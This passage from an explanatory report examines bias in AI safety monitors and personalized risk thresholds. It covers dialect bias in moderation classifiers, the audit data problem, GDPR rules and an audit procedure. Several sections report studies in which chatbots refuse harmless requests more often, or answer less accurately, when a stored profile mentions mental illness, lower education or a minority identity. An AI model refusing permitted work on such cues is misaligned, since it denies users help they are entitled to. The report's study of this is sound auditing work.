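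Other models have done better. Kaiser Permanente audited the model it uses in Washington state to predict suicide attempts and found no racial disparity. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* reports similar error rates for Black and White patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, tested two published models on 16,835 adults. One had an AUC of 0.81 for suicide attempts within 90 days, and the other had an AUC of 0.68, hardly better than the existing screening method at 0.66. These differences are a good reason to test each model on the people it will monitor.

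Small samples can make such tests nearly useless. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) used data from 755,322 visits to a Massachusetts health system. Sensitivity, the share of true cases caught, was lower for Black and Hispanic patients, and in some tests it was zero for Black patients. But those tests contained between one and twelve visits by Black patients that preceded a suicide attempt, and with only one such visit, sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%.

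### Dialect and language

Research on toxicity classifiers, which look for abusive text, shows how a monitor can mistake a way of speaking for a threat. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews two studies from 2019. In one, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem came from the human labels used in training, since annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. The other study found bias against the dialect in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

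Sabadin and colleagues then tested five open systems in eleven languages. They counted how often each system flagged harmless text that resembled hate speech, such as a reply condemning a slur, and how often it missed hateful statements that contained no slurs or profanity. The table gives results for the two largest systems.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless text flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless text flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
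|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both systems miss far more of the hate in Hindi than in English, but an auditor who looked only at false positives would conclude that they treat Hindi speakers best. The rates would be lower in ordinary chats, because the test cases were deliberately difficult and both systems were built to judge requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes the kind of safety software they recommend, which looks for harmful behaviour instead of harmful words.

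Chatbots can respond to dialect in the opposite way. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected over 24,000 answers from two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. In each prompt, they asked the model to continue a sentence from Wikipedia on a subject such as race or religion. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, Singaporean or White, while others gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

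Stating that the user was Black raised the refusal rate, but using the dialect lowered it almost to zero. The dialect prompts also produced more negative content on sensitive subjects. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect instructions with a language model's help, so real speakers might get different results. Even so, an audit that tested only stated identities would have missed the dialect's effects. Audits should therefore test both kinds of cue, and test the monitor separately from the chatbot.

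### When a model knows who is asking

A company can end up with personal thresholds without setting any. If a model reads stored facts about a user before it judges a request, those facts can change how much evidence it needs to refuse. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found an early case with Claude 3 Opus. The model refused almost 11% of ordinary test questions when a short biography described the user as a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.61% without a biography. They warned that ChatGPT's then-new memory feature could make such treatment persist.

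Later models still show the problem. In Yildirim's tests of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1% with an ordinary one, and 46.0% when the biography also mentioned a mental health condition. In a smaller test of three models, mentioning a physical disability or chronic illness instead did not consistently have the same effect. The models may have reacted to mental illness in particular, but the tests can't show whether the cause was stigma or a rule meant to protect vulnerable users.

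Memory can also make answers worse without causing refusals. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models' emotional understanding with questions such as how a man would feel about an unexpected promotion. They removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on who was asking. Adding a user profile to the instructions significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, usually for the worse. DeepSeek-R1 answered 84.85% of the questions correctly without a profile, 81.62% with a wealthy, well-connected user's profile, and 76.57% with a disadvantaged user's.

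Refusals and accuracy don't capture every difference. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) asked a model 50 questions in three versions, one with no stated identity, one from a straight user and one from an LGBTQIA+ user. The model always gave a substantive answer, but it commented on the user's identity in 39 answers to the LGBTQIA+ user and only two to the straight user. Some people may welcome such a comment, but others would prefer that the chatbot not bring up their sexuality when they asked about something else.

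Identity can also affect refusals when the request is harmless. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found an average false refusal rate of 14.68% when prompts included a sociodemographic persona, much higher than without one. Several models refused more often for the same racial, gender or religious groups. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to the statement "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." After adjusting for how often each group appeared in toxic test prompts, it found that refusal rates differed between groups by at most 1.16 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 2.16 in Teuken. Without the adjustment, an auditor might have attributed differences in the test set to the models.

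Most of these experiments simulated memory by placing a few sentences in the prompt, and none tested a company's safety monitor that uses personal thresholds. They show that identity cues can change a model's decisions, but not how often this happens to real users.

Sorting stored memories by area of life, instead of giving models one long list, looks like a promising remedy. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models. The best format reduced the influence of memories on unrelated subjects by 8.8% on average, so most of that influence remained. Withholding a memory from the monitor altogether should work better when the memory has no bearing on the harm.

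### How closer watching seems to justify itself

Personal thresholds can create a feedback loop. A flag raises the user's assumed risk, so the monitor lowers the threshold. The lower threshold produces more flags, which then look like evidence that the higher risk estimate was right.

In the previous section's figures, a lower threshold raised a harmless person's chance of a wrong flag from 0.1% to 2.1% a week. Suppose one wrong flag is enough to lower a user's threshold for a year, and each new flag restarts the year. If the weekly chances are independent, a harmless user has a 67% chance of at least one more wrong flag during that year, compared with 5% for a harmless user at the normal threshold. Most harmless users who are wrongly flagged would therefore still have the lower threshold after the first year. If it lasted only 13 weeks, about three-quarters of them would return to the normal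 threshold without another flag.

Human review breaks this loop if only confirmed violations lower a threshold. But even confirmed cases can mislead a company about which groups are more dangerous. Suppose two groups of 100,000 users each contain 100 dangerous users. The company watches the first group more closely and catches 80 of its dangerous users, but only 40 in the second. In its records, the first group will look twice as dangerous. If the company then lowers that group's threshold, it will catch even more of the group's dangerous users, although the true rates are equal.

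A company can reduce this distortion by recording the threshold used for each flag and, when it estimates a group's risk, counting only confirmed cases that the ordinary threshold would also have flagged. This works only if the signals identify dangerous people equally well in both groups and reviewers examine both groups equally closely.

The feedback loop can also make a monitor miss more cases. If a suicide monitor misses people who describe distress in an unfamiliar dialect, the company will confirm few cases among them. It may then conclude that their risk is low and make the monitor even less sensitive to their messages.

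### Measuring groups without building profiles

To compare error rates across groups, an auditor has to know which users belong to which group. Without that data, a company may never notice that its monitor flags one group five times as often as others. But recording everyone's ethnicity, religion or health to check for discrimination creates data that someone could use to discriminate. There are three main ways to get the data, and each has drawbacks.

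| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers state their own group | Accurate labels, given with consent | People who distrust the monitor are least likely to join |
| Software infers the group from language, names or location | Covers all users | Creates sensitive profiles without asking, and some are wrong |
| An outside auditor holds the labels and returns only totals | The company never sees anyone's group | Somebody still has to supply the labels, and the auditor's copy can leak |

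Wrong inferences can also hide unfairness. Suppose two groups of equal size have false positive rates of 0.72% and 0.14%, and the software assigns 80% of each group's members correctly. The measured rates would be about 0.60% and 0.26%, so a fivefold difference would look like little more than a twofold one. If the software guesses from dialect, it may also be wrong most often about the people whose treatment the auditor is trying to measure.

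The best arrangement is probably a volunteer panel run by an outside auditor. Volunteers tell the auditor which group they belong to, and the company sends the auditor the volunteers' flags under code numbers. The auditor reports only totals for each group and leaves out very small groups, because a total of one could identify somebody.

Panels have to be large. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that when errors occur in 10% of cases, an auditor needs about 200 cases per group to detect that one group's error rate is 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. A monitor that covers a million people needs an error rate far below 10%. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, the auditor would need roughly 23,500 harmless users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's rate is twice the other's.

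Miss rates are even harder to measure on real users, because in the example service a group that makes up 5% of users would contain only about five dangerous people. The auditor needs scripted test conversations instead, and members of the group should write or check them, since translations often don't resemble how people speak. For health conditions that few users would disclose to a panel, tests with invented profiles can reveal unequal treatment without collecting anybody's health data.

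### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation matters to anyone facing a personal threshold because it restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their side, and contest the decision.

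A slightly more careful answer probably isn't significant enough to fall under the article, but an automatic ban from a service that someone needs for work may well be. The article is stricter about sensitive data such as health, religion and ethnic origin, which such automated decisions may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An automatic ban that depended on someone's history of depression would therefore be hard to justify.

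A company can't avoid the article just by having an employee click "approve". In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another party relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a risk score could count as the decision if reviewers almost always follow it. In February 2025, in a case about a credit check for a mobile phone contract, the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

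The regulation also lets people have inaccurate data corrected. But it restricts the data an audit needs, because a company generally can't process information about ethnicity, religion or health unless a specific exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, which gives audits that use volunteer panels a legal advantage over audits that infer which groups people belong to.

These rules may change. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that member states had agreed on a position for reforming the regulation (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The reform now goes to negotiations with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the current text still applies.

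### An audit procedure

A company can check personal thresholds before introducing them and again whenever it changes the model or the memory it uses. The first two steps test for unfair treatment, and the rest limit the damage when the tests miss it.

1. Compare error rates by group. The auditor should report false positives and misses separately, with the number of cases behind each rate. Some gaps will be due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues show that if ten groups all have a true error rate of 10% and the auditor tests 100 cases from each, the best and worst groups will differ by about nine percentage points on average. To see how large a gap chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the results among the groups many times.

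2. Change only the identity cue. The auditor runs the same conversation with no profile, an ordinary profile, and that profile with one added fact, such as a mental health condition. A separate set should change the dialect but not the meaning. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, adding the condition causes 30 new flags and removes 10. If the condition made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 450 tests. The company should write down beforehand which facts may affect which response.

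3. Let old flags expire. A flag that a reviewer has cleared should stop affecting the threshold immediately. A confirmed violation should do so after a fixed period, which the company can base on how soon people who break the rules tend to do it again. Unreviewed flags should never lower a threshold.

4. Tell users. The company's public rules should name the kinds of information that can change a threshold. Someone who loses access should learn whether an earlier violation or an inferred trait contributed to the decision, unless saying so would endanger somebody.

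5. Offer an appeal to a person. The reviewer should have the power to reverse the decision and should read the conversation before seeing the risk score, which could otherwise bias their reading. Kath and colleagues suggest that a language model could collect the user's explanation and summarize it for the reviewer. That could speed up appeals, but the reviewer should also see the user's own words, because a model that misread someone's dialect the first time may misread it again. The company should compare success rates by group, since a high rate in one group may mean that the monitor wrongly flags its members more often.

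6. Correct the record. If the novelist wins an appeal, restoring the account isn't enough. The company should remove the points from the risk score, fix any summary that treats the stalker as real, and recalculate the threshold. It should also send the correction to anyone who received the original accusation. Otherwise the next chapter will start with the old suspicion already counted against its author.
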